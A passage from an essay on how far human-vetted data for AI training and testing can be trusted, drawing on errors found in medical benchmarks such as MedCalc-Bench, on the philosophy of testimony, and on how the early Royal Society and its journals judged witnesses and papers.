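# How communities of verification grow, and what this means for human-vetted data

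## What does it take to trust data you did not check yourself?

Human-vetted data are texts, questions, answers and ratings that people have written or checked before anyone uses them to train or test an artificial intelligence system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on such data at several stages of development, but the engineers who use the data can check only a small part themselves. Every community that produces knowledge has faced the same problem and has had to decide whose checks to accept. A chemist relies on the label on the bottle, for example, and a historian relies on the editor who read the manuscripts. The methods these communities developed, and what happened to those methods as the communities grew, are relevant to how far anyone can trust a dataset now that machines write much of the world's text.

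In MedCalc-Bench, a public set of about 11,000 questions, a model must read a description of a patient and calculate a standard medical score. In one question, the patient is an 87-year-old man who came to hospital with a high fever and no appetite, and the model must calculate his creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well his kidneys filter the blood. The recorded answer is 25.238 millilitres a minute. For a man, the formula is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × blood creatinine). With the recorded values (87 years, 48 kg, 1.4 mg/dL), that is 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8, which matches the recorded answer.

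So anyone can redo the sum, but a user must trust others about whether the answer is right, whether a person wrote it, and whether someone competent checked it. The question does not say which day's creatinine value to use, and the man's creatinine may well have changed before he died of his illness, so the answer could be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) traced how the benchmark's makers produced their answers. They took the patient descriptions from published case reports, used the language model GPT-4 to pick out the values, and wrote scripts to do the arithmetic. The makers, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools, reviewed all 1,047 test items by hand.

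These three things don't always go together. People write plenty of bad items. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician's review of several widely used medical question sets. One set, MedMCQA, draws on Indian medical entrance examinations and on mock tests by medical professionals. One of its questions is about the right blade angle for a dental procedure, but the four possible answers read only "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another set, MedQA, comes from licensing examinations, and one of its questions depends on a heart tracing that nobody copied across with the text.

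Machines can produce sound material. In HealthBench, another set that Warner and colleagues describe, models generated most of the 5,000 medical conversations, while 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for grading the replies. Ye and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute the MedCalc-Bench answers without seeing the originals. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched Gemini's in 37 cases and the benchmark's in 10. Because these cases were chosen for their disagreement, these proportions are a poor guide to a typical item. Across the whole test set, an estimated 27% or more of the benchmark's original answers are wrong or impossible to compute, even though its makers had reviewed them by hand.

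### Judging the item and judging where it came from

There are two broad ways to decide whether to admit an item. Content vetting means examining the item itself, for example by redoing the sum, looking for the missing picture, or asking whether the answer follows. Source vetting means judging the item by who produced it and how. Content vetting catches the missing heart tracing at a glance, whoever wrote the question, but checking each item takes knowledge and time, and may not show who wrote it. Source vetting takes little effort because a collector can accept everything from a licensing examination in one decision, but this lets in the broken questions too.

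Some faults can be found only by knowing an item's provenance, the record of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. Ye and colleagues give the example of converting a methadone dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied a daily dose above 60 mg by 12, and the current guidance multiplies by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg or 329 mg, and some US states still appear to follow the older guidance. Even a competent checker cannot say whether the answer is right without knowing which rule the question's writer had in mind. Editors of ancient texts met this difficulty long ago. Book and Sword's *Science as Verified Trust* describes how a printed Greek text of Herodotus includes notes on where it departs from the manuscripts, so that readers who will never see a manuscript can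 still find the doubtful passages.

A vetted corpus is a collection of data whose items were admitted under a stated checking procedure. Outsiders can assess the procedure because it is stated. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a collection for testing whether models can spot faulty steps in medical reasoning, is a fairly full example. It had 86 physicians at Chinese hospitals review 14,982 candidate items, and in 98.6% of the review records a different physician checked the first one's work. It also records which chains of reasoning came from experts and which from a model. In the training portion, 3,244 came from experts and 3,626 from a model, so more than half are synthetic, meaning model-generated.

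That half is not synthetic contamination, because its makers labelled it. Synthetic contamination means unlabelled machine-made items in data believed to come from people. Hospitals are a worrying case, since staff now use generative models to draft parts of medical records. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which later models train on those records as though clinicians had written every word. Repeated training on model output can lead to model collapse, the loss of rare cases and then of quality. A contaminating item may be perfectly accurate, but the belief about its source is wrong, and so is any source vetting that relied on that belief.

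Another fault is test leakage, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Even correct questions written by people can leak. *MedPRMBench* checked for questions that appeared in both its training and test portions and removed nine. The check compared the questions' wording after converting it to a standard form, so it would probably miss paraphrased questions.

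### What an error does at each stage

Developers use data at three points in the life of a language model. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. A single false sentence usually does little harm because the model also learns from everything else in the text on that subject, though a falsehood repeated across thousands of pages can do more. In later training, they use a much smaller set of data: model answers written by people, ratings by annotators (people paid to write, label or rate data), and questions with reference answers that a program uses to score the model's attempts. Each item affects the model more at this stage, and if it contains an error, the developers end up rewarding that error. Testing does not change the model, but a wrong answer key misleads the people who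 read the score.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect at the last two of these points. For testing, they graded four leading models from early 2026 against the original MedCalc-Bench answers and against their own corrected versions. The original answers understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

On the training side they took two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained both on the same 4,593 questions, one copy with the original answers and one with the recomputed ones. The reward for each attempt was

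R = 0.1 × (the answer is readable) + 0.9 × (the answer is close enough to the reference),

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For every question the program drew eight attempts, subtracted the average reward of the eight from each, and made the above-average attempts more likely in future. Both copies began at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had worked out. Late in training the copy with the original answers averaged 38.4% and the other 51.9%.

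That gap of 13.5 points comes from only 50 questions, the ones where the two sets of answers differed most. On a larger set of 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, but that answer key came largely from the same recomputation used to train the winning copy, which must have raised its score somewhat. On other medical tests the gap was about one point. The winning copy does seem to be better, but it is much less clear by how much.

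The reward formula may also explain why so many bad reference answers did not do more damage. If a reference answer is wrong in some haphazard way and none of the eight readable attempts matches it, all eight earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns almost nothing from the question. The harmful errors are the ones a model can learn to reproduce. One MedCalc-Bench script counted a component of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. A model that learns to make the same mistake is rewarded, while an attempt that gives the patient's correct score is not. If this is correct, the number of errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do in training, and vetting should focus more on the consistent ones.

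### Why nobody can check everything

Users could check the data themselves, but this can take a lot of time and expertise. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions and spent a reported median of 29 minutes on each. Their answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time, but that figure doesn't represent MedQA as a whole, because four-fifths of the sample was deliberately drawn from questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the key. Such a sample will include faulty keys as well as hard questions. At that rate, one clinician would need about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work, to answer the 12,723 questions in the American part of MedQA. Easier questions would take less time, but MedQA is also a small dataset. An engineer with no medical training would still have to trust the clinician's answers.

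Philosophers discuss this dependence under the name of testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the word applies whenever one person tells something to another, not only in court. A witness, in this broad sense, is someone whose report serves as evidence for people who did not see what it describes. Philosophers long held testimony in low regard. Burnyeat's *How do I know?* recalls Plato's example of a jury that reaches the correct verdict on a crime it did not see. Plato denied that the jurors knew who did it, because he thought only an eyewitness could know.

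C. A. J. Coady's book *Testimony* (1992) is the fullest modern attack on that tradition. Coady held that almost nothing anyone knows is free of other people's word. Lipton's *The Epistemology of Testimony* (1998) extends the point to laboratory work, where an experimenter who trusts only personal observation has still relied on "all those labels on the chemicals". Coady also thought that a careful person could not first establish independently that testimony is generally reliable and only then accept it, for two reasons set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The first is that to confirm that Alice tells the truth I may need Bill, and to confirm Bill I need Carly, and so on until I run out of people or come back to Alice. The second is that nobody has time to confirm for themselves the many facts of history, medicine and biology that a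 fair test would require.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) examined how laypeople depend on experts. In his central case, person B believes something because B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B may be unable to follow A's reasons. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is competent, but then B has to trust C as well. Hardwig still considered this dependence rational, because "intellect is too small and life too short" for people to check everything themselves. Scientists also depend on each other in this way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 47 rare particle events after sifting some 300,000 candidates. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number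 in the paper.

Hardwig went further and claimed that B's reasons for trusting the expert, A, are evidence only that A knows the subject, not evidence for what A believes. Ben Almassi replies in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that a good reason to trust an expert is evidence for what the expert asserts. Almassi's view seems more natural for someone choosing a dataset, because learning that a kidney specialist wrote an answer ought to raise one's confidence in it. But the disagreement doesn't affect the practical problem, since both Hardwig and Almassi accept that B's reasons are only as good as A's.

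Two of Hardwig's remarks also apply to data. The first is that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. For the 87-year-old man's creatinine level, the chain ends with the staff who treated him. For the answer to the question, it passes through GPT-4, and Ye and colleagues found cases where that link had failed, including one in which the model seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. The second is that bias and bad faith matter more to outsiders than to colleagues. Hardwig thought so because colleagues can test the argument and will find the fault, while outsiders have only the person to go on. Content vetting is therefore mostly open to people who already know the subject, and everyone else has to rely on the source.

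Philosophers still disagree about how much reason a listener needs before believing what someone says. Coady and Hardwig think people may accept what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. Their opponents find this gullible, and their usual example is an unknown blogger on an arbitrary website, whom this rule would have us believe because we have no reason not to. The example is still relevant because much pretraining text comes from such websites, and it is now harder to be sure that a person wrote it.

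Lipton, who reviewed Coady's book alongside one by the historian Steven Shapin, observed that the two drew different problems from our reliance on testimony. Coady asks what justifies that reliance, while Shapin asks how a community manages it by deciding which testimony to accept. Anyone who assembles data for a model faces Shapin's problem, which divides into two questions. How does checking grow with a community once its members are too many to know one another? And what does the answer imply for human-vetted data when some of the contributors may be machines? Shapin's own case was the Royal Society of London in the 17th century, whose motto, *Nullius in verba*, appeared to rule out taking anyone's word.

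## How did the early Royal Society decide whose testimony counted?

The Society's members, called Fellows, could not have followed their motto literally, since most of them learned of most experiments from other people. Robert Boyle, the natural philosopher whose work became the model for the Society's early experiments, had a rule closer to what they did. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, quotes Boyle's advice to cite other writers not as "judges, but as witnesses". Nobody had to accept a theory because Aristotle had taught it, but a report that somebody had tried something and seen a particular result was evidence, and other people had to decide whether to believe it.

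Boyle's best-known instrument, an air-pump, made that decision unusually hard. Robert Hooke, then Boyle's assistant, largely built it in 1659. A glass globe holding about 30 quarts sat on a brass cylinder with a piston inside. The operator opened a stopcock between the two and cranked the piston down, so some of the globe's air spread into the cylinder. Then he closed the stopcock, opened a valve and drove the piston back up to push that air out. After many strokes the piston became too hard to move, and Boyle counted the globe as empty or nearly empty. The pump was difficult to work and often leaked.

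The air pump was also very expensive, though being a son of the Earl of Cork helped Boyle afford it. Shapin could trace no more than seven pumps in the decade after the invention. Boyle soon gave the original to the Royal Society and had one or two improved versions of his own. There was one in The Hague and one in Paris, probably one in Cambridge and perhaps one in Halifax. Almost everyone who wanted to know what happened inside the emptied globe had to rely on the few people who had watched the experiments.

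Boyle wanted his results to count as "matters of fact", things people could be practically certain about even while they disagreed about the causes, just as anyone can be sure what hour a clock shows without knowing how it works. A result that only one man had seen needed more witnesses before it counted as a matter of fact. Shapin describes three "technologies" for getting them. The material technology was the air pump. The literary technology was a way of writing that let distant readers follow an experiment. The social technology was a set of conventions about how experimenters should treat one another and one another's claims. The three overlapped a good deal. For example, the pump's cost was one of the main reasons people gave for founding scientific societies, which could share it.

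### More witnesses in the room

Boyle took his reasoning about witnesses from criminal trials. He wrote that one witness was not enough to convict a man of murder, but two of equal credit ordinarily were, because the most likely reason for two probable testimonies to agree is that they are true. Together, the testimonies might amount to a "moral certainty", enough for a judge to pass a death sentence. Thomas Sprat, who published a history and defence of the Society in 1667, argued that if courts would decide matters of life and property on the word of two or three people, nobody could complain about knowledge that rested on the word of sixty or a hundred.

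This argument works when the witnesses' mistakes are independent. If each witness has a one-in-ten chance of misreporting a result, the chance that two witnesses are both wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred, and the chance that three are all wrong is one in a thousand. But sixty people who watch the same leaking pump will all see the same misleading result, so the last fifty-nine add very little to the first. Adding witnesses does not remove these shared mistakes, which are called correlated errors.

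The Society held the early trials of its pump in its ordinary meeting rooms. Hooke drew up a procedure for some of those present to sign the register of each experiment. For the trials that mattered most, Boyle also named his witnesses and gave their qualifications. The experiment he had most looked forward to was putting a mercury barometer inside the globe and pumping out the air. The mercury should fall if air pressure had been holding it up. Boyle named three professors as witnesses, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, and called them "judicious and illustrious".

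Experiments had far fewer witnesses than Sprat claimed. Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, estimates that average attendance at the weekly meetings was probably no more than forty, and found that Boyle never named more than three witnesses to any experiment. The experiments shown at meetings had also usually been done before. Hooke, whom the Society employed as its curator of experiments, tried things at home until they worked and then showed them to the Fellows. When a showing failed, they told him to go away and practise. Sprat's defence was that the few people at the original trial carried the eyes and imaginations of the whole company into the laboratory with them. Perhaps they did, but Fellows who saw mainly successful trials could not tell how many had failed, and Hooke's diary records many failures.

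### Witnesses who were not there

Repeating an experiment with a second pump guards against a leak better than having a second person watch the first pump. Boyle hoped others would repeat his experiments, and he wrote his first book on the pump, *New Experiments* (1660), as a letter to a nephew, with enough detail for the nephew to repeat them. Hardly anyone managed to. Some seven years after the first trials, Boyle admitted that he had heard of only "one or two engines" in working order, and of one or two new experiments by their owners. Little had changed by the mid-1670s. He had come to think that nobody, himself included, would ever repeat many of the experiments, and he gave this as a reason for recording their small details.

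Even with two working pumps, it was hard to agree on a result. The Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens filled a tube with water cleared of air bubbles, stood it in the globe of his own pump and pumped out the air. On Boyle's account of air pressure, the water should have dropped, but it stayed up. Boyle suggested that Huygens's pump leaked. When Hooke got the same result in London, the leading Fellows decided that his pump leaked too. They changed their minds only after Huygens came to London and produced the effect in front of witnesses, and Boyle saw it for himself. From then on, they blamed the pump if the water fell. So to learn anything from a repetition, the Fellows needed to know which pumps were sound, and they judged this partly by whether a pump gave the result they expected.

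Since so few people could repeat the work, Boyle depended mainly on what Shapin calls virtual witnessing. A virtual witness reads a report so detailed that he can picture the experiment and assent to it without having been there. In principle, an experiment could have any number of such witnesses. Boyle apologised for being long-winded, but said he wrote at length so that readers would not distrust new and surprising results. He paid for engravings of the actual machine, with shading and cut-away parts, and one picture shows a mouse lying dead in the globe. He reported trials that had failed and joints that had leaked, which reassured beginners who had trouble with their own pumps and suggested that he was not hiding awkward results. He also left a visible gap on the page between what had happened and what he thought it meant. He used "perhaps" and "it seems" in his explanations and reserved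 a confident tone for the facts.

Such details are harder to make up than a bare result, and they give an expert something to test for consistency. But they don't prove that anything happened, so the reader still has to trust the writer. Boyle chose which details to include, and, as Shapin points out, no report can list every circumstance that might have affected an experiment.

### Why a gentleman's word counted

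Boyle wanted a witness to know the matter and report it honestly. Others can judge a man's knowledge to some extent from his training and past work, but honesty is harder to observe. Shapin's best-known claim, developed at length in *A Social History of Truth* (1994), is that English society already assumed a gentleman told the truth, and that the experimenters brought the manners of gentlemen into natural philosophy.

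The assumption rested on the idea that gentlemen were independent. A gentleman had his own income and no master, so he supposedly had little to gain by lying. A servant might say what his employer wanted, and a merchant might have something to sell. Boyle's technicians, whom he paid and rarely named, therefore did not count as witnesses. Neither did women, whom men of his class considered dependent. Sprat accepted that the Society needed people of many trades, but he thought it essential that most Fellows be gentlemen, "free, and unconfin'd".

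Manners also discouraged disagreement, because denying a gentleman's report of something he had seen amounted to calling him a liar. In 1667 one Fellow openly disbelieved some physicians in Danzig who had reported putting animal blood into people. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, took him aside and asked how he would feel if the physicians treated a report of his in the same way. When the philosopher Henry More denied one of Boyle's results on water pressure, Boyle remarked that More had been too civil to call him a liar outright, and pointed out that the king had seen the experiment. These manners kept people on speaking terms, which the Society badly needed because it depended on other people's reports. They must also have made it harder to say that a gentleman was mistaken.

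Standing also decided whom Boyle let in. Shapin infers from the surviving letters that Boyle admitted people he knew whose rank gave them a claim, people he knew of by reputation, and strangers with an introduction from someone in either group. Such an introduction is a form of vouching, in which an accepted member of a community answers for an outsider. One letter of introduction from 1685 describes the visitor as the eldest son of a diplomat and doesn't mention any scientific ability.

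### The transfusion of Arthur Coga

In 1667 the Society wanted to transfuse animal blood into a person, and some of the evidence would have to come from the recipient. The Fellows chose Arthur Coga, who was available because he was poor and possibly mad. But he was also a Cambridge graduate, and Shapin suggests that this made his account of his own sensations worth having.

Edmund King, who carried out the experiment with fellow physician Richard Lower, wrote the report reprinted in The Public Domain Review's *Arthur Coga's Blood Transfusion (1667)*. On 23 November, before "many considerable and intelligent persons", they opened an artery in a young sheep and let its blood run through a silver pipe into a bowl. About 12 ounces came out in almost a minute. The pipe meant for Coga's arm was too big for the vein, so they used one about a third smaller. They let out 6 or 7 ounces of his blood,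 connected him to the sheep with pipes and quills, and let the sheep's blood run into him for at least two minutes.

Nobody measured how much blood Coga received. King and Lower supposed that the smaller pipe would pass about as much in two minutes as the larger had passed in one, lowered the figure because the flow would have slackened, and arrived at 9 or 10 ounces. To show that the blood had kept moving, King wrote that they had felt a pulse in the vein just beyond the pipe, and that the blood was still running in a full stream when they drew the pipe out. This is careful virtual witnessing, with enough detail for a reader to see that the estimate of volume is the weak point. That much sheep's blood can set off a dangerous immune reaction, so Coga's good health afterwards is some reason to suspect that he received less. King and Lower evidently saw the problem with their estimate, because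 they planned to weigh the sheep before and after the next attempt.

They trusted Coga's word more on some matters than on others. When he said that the blood had not felt hot, contrary to a French report of a similar experiment, they believed him and supposed that it had cooled in the long pipes. King was more cautious about Coga's written account of the good the transfusion had done him, saying that Coga claimed more benefit "than we think fit to own as yet". This seems right, because a patient is the best available witness to whether his arm feels hot, but a much worse one to whether he is cured.

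Coga fits the gentleman thesis only in part. He had a degree, but he was poor, and according to The Public Domain Review he was paid a guinea to take part. King and Lower seem to have judged each of his claims by what he was in a position to know, rather than dismissing everything he said because he was paid. According to the archive entry for the Royal Society's *An Account Of the Experiment of Transfusion*, the Fellows heard King's report on 5 December, and it then appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions*, which Oldenburg edited.

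### Hobbes's objection

The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought the Society's witnesses were worth much less than it supposed. He made the case in *Dialogus physicus*, a Latin dialogue of August 1661 that Shapin and Schaffer (1985) print in English in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*. One speaker, who admires the experimenters, explains that about fifty learned men meet every week at Gresham College in London. The other, who stands for Hobbes, asks why only fifty, since surely they meet in a public place where anyone can come and give an opinion on what he sees. The admirer admits that the place is not public. Hobbes's speaker replies that the master of the place could then turn the fifty into a hundred if he wished.

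Hobbes had the number of members about right. In December 1660 the Society limited itself to 55, plus anyone of the rank of baron or above. It raised the limit a few months later and had 115 Fellows by May 1663, but the larger membership hardly answers his objection that the experimenters chose their own witnesses. Hobbes also asked whether a result was suspect unless all the Fellows saw it at the same moment. If they saw it at different times, or only some of them saw it, the rest were taking somebody's word, as they did with any traveller's description of a strange animal.

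Hobbes was right about access. A draft rule of 1663 required non-members to leave when the president took the chair, though barons, privy councillors and eminent foreigners could stay. Lorenzo Magalotti, a well-connected visitor from Florence, wrote in 1668 that he got as far as the door and turned back because he understood that visitors could not just watch and had to offer opinions like everyone else. Shapin doubts that Magalotti is wholly reliable, and there is no evidence that Hobbes ever asked to attend.

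Hobbes was also right about testimony, but that point weakens Boyle's case less, because Boyle had not claimed to do without testimony and had compared his own witnesses to those in a murder trial. If experiments depend on testimony like everything else, the Society's results were only as good as the way it chose and questioned witnesses, which is what Shapin and his critics disagree about.

### Did the Fellows really take a gentleman's word?

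The historians John Schuster and Alan Taylor attacked the gentleman thesis in a 1997 article, "Blind Trust". Schuster summarises their case in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*. He accepts that all knowledge needs trust, but denies that good manners explain which reports people believed. England was full of gentlemen who disagreed about church government, the powers of the king and the nature of matter, so knowing only that somebody was a gentleman was no use. Schuster and Taylor re-examined Shapin's examples of Boyle's work and concluded that Boyle accepted reports that suited his theory of matter, or the established mathematics of fluids, and then described the choice in the language of civility.

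Schuster also complains that Shapin treats facts as free of theory, as if people simply collected them. This is rather unfair to *Pump and Circumstance*, which describes the line between fact and theory as a convention that Boyle worked hard to maintain. The Society's own records contain evidence more damaging to Shapin's account.

Schuster (2008), in *Organising the 'Experimental Life' at the Early Royal Society*, follows three investigations through those records. In 1664 the Fellows became interested in May-dew, which many scholars connected with the origin of life. Thomas Henshaw, whom Schuster describes as a royal confidant and privy councillor, told them he had taken several ounces of salt from a barrel of dew and had seen insects breed in it. Few Fellows had a better claim to be believed on standing alone, but the meeting still asked him for a written account, and then instructed its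 operator to repeat as many of the experiments as he could under supervision. A year later it asked another Fellow, John Pell, to repeat them again.

Shapin could fairly reply that this is just the multiplication of witnesses that Boyle recommended, and that nobody called Henshaw a liar. The Huygens episode is similar, since Boyle blamed the pump and did not question Huygens's honesty. But if the Fellows wanted a privy councillor's experiments done again, his rank can have protected him only from being accused of dishonesty, and did not establish that he was right.

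Theory could also override what everybody had seen. In 1679 and 1680 Hooke melted pairs of metals together to show that the particles of one slip into gaps in the other, making the mixture denser than the average of the two. A mixture of tin and lead turned out less dense than expected. Hooke dismissed the result because it conflicted with Archimedes, and the others did not object. The Fellows had separated fact from theory more successfully in 1672, when Isaac Newton sent the Society his new account of light and colour. They asked for his main prism experiment to be performed before witnesses. Hooke, who had a rival theory, agreed that the experiment came out as Newton said but denied that it settled which theory was right.

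Readers elsewhere saw very little of this. The *Philosophical Transactions* printed Henshaw's findings on his authority alone and left out the Society's own work on them. In Newton's case, Oldenburg cut the references to mathematics and every sign that a Fellow had objected. Schuster thinks the Society wanted to look like an impartial carrier of other people's news. The virtual witness got the results without the checks that the Fellows had insisted on, much as somebody today might receive a dataset with no record of which items a second person reviewed.

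### Courts, Florence and counterfeit gentlemen

If gentlemanly manners produced the Society's way of handling facts, people without those manners should have handled facts differently. A useful comparison is the Accademia del Cimento, an experimental academy in Florence that began in 1657, before the Royal Society existed, under the patronage of the ruling Medici family. Schuster reports the findings of Luciano Boschiero, who studied the academy's letters, diaries and drafts. The academy's members included followers of Aristotle and followers of the newer mechanical philosophy, and they argued constantly over theory. Yet in its one publication, the *Saggi*, they appeared as plain reporters of experiments, and the patrons kept out cosmology and open attacks on Aristotle. So an Italian court academy arrived at much the same public style as the English gentlemen of the Royal Society, perhaps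 because both groups had disputes they did not want to make public. Boschiero was Schuster's student, so his findings are not quite independent support for Schuster's argument.

The law is another rival source. Barbara Shapiro, a historian of English law and science, argued in *A Culture of Fact* (2000) that lawyers used the word "fact" before scientists did. In law, a matter of fact was an alleged deed, and a jury decided whether it had happened. Most jurors were not gentlemen, and neither were many of the witnesses they believed. Courts considered witnesses' rank, but also their number, whether they had been in a position to see, whether they had a stake in the outcome and whether their stories agreed.

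*We Beg to Differ*, a chapter on Shapin and Schaffer's critics, reports a related argument by Rose-Mary Sargent, who found in the common law a model for experimental reasoning in which the experience of experts was fundamental. Boyle's murder trial, Sprat's two or three witnesses and Hooke's signed register all fit the legal account well. Shapin has a partial answer. Legal writers seldom felt a need to explain why some people were more believable than others, which he takes to mean that everyone already knew from the ordinary ranking of English society. He may be right, but rank would then be only one consideration among several, and the others have little to do with manners.

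Rank was also a poor signal of honesty. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, points out that a man could be a gentleman by birth, brave deeds, education or money, and that people argued about who qualified. Anyone could buy a book of manners and learn to act like a gentleman. The pamphleteer Philip Stubbes complained that it was very hard to tell who was one. Boyle's own father had made the family's fortune, and its noble ancestors were, Wintroub says, fictional. This doesn't mean that Boyle lied about his pump, but a sign of honesty that people can imitate becomes less informative as more of them have reason to, and membership of the Society was one more reason.

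Hogarth and Witmore (2020), in *Reflexive witnessing*, statistically compared the language of Royal Society authors with a wider range of texts from the period. They found the features of modesty and witnessing that earlier historians had described, but also the same kind of writing outside the Society. So Boyle was probably refining a way of reporting that his readers already knew.

### How much of the thesis is left

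Shapin's descriptions of how people behaved hold up well. Boyle wrote for readers who would never see an air pump and had to take a great deal on trust, and social standing decided who could enter the room and whom it was safe to contradict. The larger claim, that experimental science began when Boyle's circle adopted the code of gentlemen, looks too strong. Too much of the practice has parallels in English courts or in Florence, and the Fellows repeated a privy councillor's experiments before relying on them.

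Gentlemanly standing is therefore best understood as an easy but not very reliable test of honesty, one of Boyle's two requirements. To test for the other, knowledge, the Fellows had to examine the claim itself, as they did with Henshaw's dew and Coga's supposed cure. In the terms used for data, they vetted sources by rank and content by supervised repetition. They used rank freely because it took no effort, and reserved repetition for claims that somebody cared enough about to pursue.

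Judging witnesses by rank and reputation and repeating experiments at meetings both depended on the Society being small. Rank and reputation were useful to people who knew one another or had a friend in common, and a single curator could repeat only a limited number of experiments for a meeting of forty people.

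## What happened to checking as the scientific community grew?

Over the three centuries after Boyle's air pump, the Royal Society moved most of its checking from the meeting room to its journals. Its archive holds registers of submitted papers, committee minutes and expert reviewers' reports, so historians can trace in unusual detail how one community's methods changed as it grew.

Most scientific journals now rely on peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to people who work in the same field, called referees, and uses their advice to decide whether to publish it. Refereeing developed after the 17th century, though many people believe it began with the first issue of the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. The Royal Society's own publishing arm credited the journal with establishing the principle when it described itself for a conference in 2019. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*,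 traces the belief to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who misunderstood or misdated some of Henry Oldenburg's letters. *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) points out that their article then jumped from the 17th century to the 20th, and so missed the period in which refereeing developed.

Oldenburg ran the *Transactions* as a private venture and hoped to make a living from it. He had to work hard to find enough to print, mostly by writing to learned men across Europe, and only occasionally asked for anyone else's judgement. Much of what he and his successors printed was news. Charles Bazerman, in *Reporting the Experiment*, went through 14 volumes from 1665 to 1800 and found that experiments took up only 5 to 20% of every volume but the last. The rest included accounts of earthquakes, dissections and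 journeys to China, and an interview with the young Mozart.

The Society's Council licensed each issue for printing, but as part of a system of state censorship aimed at sedition and heresy rather than as scientific review. Moxham and Fyfe know of only one work that the Council refused, a treatise on bees. When Robert Hooke would not cut some speculative passages from his book *Micrographia*, the Council let him publish them with a disclaimer that the Society was not responsible, because it cared more about avoiding blame if he was wrong than about whether he was right.

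### A committee that voted in silence

For 75 years after Oldenburg's death in 1677, other officers of the Society edited the *Transactions*, still in a private capacity. Few readers understood this, and in 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor who had failed to become a Fellow, took advantage of the confusion. He published a mock review of the Society's "works" that made fun of weak papers going back to 1665. He suggested several improvements to one paper's method of catching waterfowl in Ceylon, in which the hunter waded in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head and pulled the birds under by their feet.

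The editor died a few months later, and the Council took over the journal. From 1752 its members also met as a Committee of Papers to decide what to print. *A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The committee listened to the secretary's summary of each paper and then voted by secret ballot, without discussion. Any member could ask to hear the whole paper, and the committee could invite a Fellow who knew the subject to come and vote.

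The ban on discussion was meant to stop powerful members from swaying the others, and the secret ballot let a Fellow vote against a colleague's paper without starting a quarrel. Voting in silence also keeps people's judgements more independent, and Sprat's argument about sixty witnesses depended on that independence. But the members usually judged from the same summary, so they would all miss a flaw that it left out. They also could not ask an author for another experiment. The Academy of Sciences in Paris, which advised the king on patents, could spend a year or more on an outsider's submission and sometimes checked the experiments. The London committee was much quicker, and around 1800 it printed about 65% of the papers the Society had heard.

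The Royal Society did not claim to have verified the papers it published. From 1752 it printed a notice at the front of each volume that its rule was "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". The committee chose papers because their subjects were important or unusual, or because the author had treated them well. It did not vouch for "the certainty of the facts", which rested on the author's credit. One motive for the notice was to stop inventors from advertising that the Society had approved their schemes. The Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society copied the system about thirty years later and admitted that a majority vote was "not an infallible test of excellence".

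The Society kept printing this notice for two centuries, until 1957 according to Moxham and Fyfe, or 1959 according to the later book. The Society still relied on it in 1944, when the rabbi Solomon Schonfeld asked whether the journals would accept papers on Nazi "race hygiene". The physiologist A. V. Hill, then one of the Society's secretaries, had publicly attacked the Nazi regime. He replied that most Fellows would certainly regard the subject as pseudo-science, but quoted the notice to explain why the Society as a body could not condemn it.

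The notice was a good label by the standard that matters for a vetted corpus, because it told readers which check the committee had made and which it had not. Many readers seem to have ignored it. The University of St Andrews' *What was the function of early peer review?* describes how publication became prestigious for authors, even though the Society repeatedly denied that it guaranteed anything. Dataset users may be just as likely to treat "selected" as "verified", even when the dataset's makers explain the difference.

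### Vouching for papers

Before the committee considered a paper, a Fellow had to "communicate" it to a meeting, either by submitting his own work or by vouching for somebody else's. By the 1780s the president could cite this as a rule, although it was unwritten. It worked like the letters of introduction that visitors had brought to Boyle's laboratory, and it kept perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle from taking up the committee's time. It also made refusals awkward, because turning down a paper meant criticising the Fellow who had sent it in.

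In the 18th century, a Fellow who communicated a paper vouched largely for the author's social standing. By 1896, the Society's secretaries were telling Fellows that they were vouching for the paper's scientific value. This was much harder, and a Fellow could do it properly only by reading the paper and knowing the subject.

### Reports that nobody would sign

In 1830 two Fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, published attacks on how the Society was run. Granville argued that science had become too specialised for a committee of 21 to judge every paper. Babbage printed an earlier reform proposal that the committee should have time to examine papers carefully and should write to authors when necessary.

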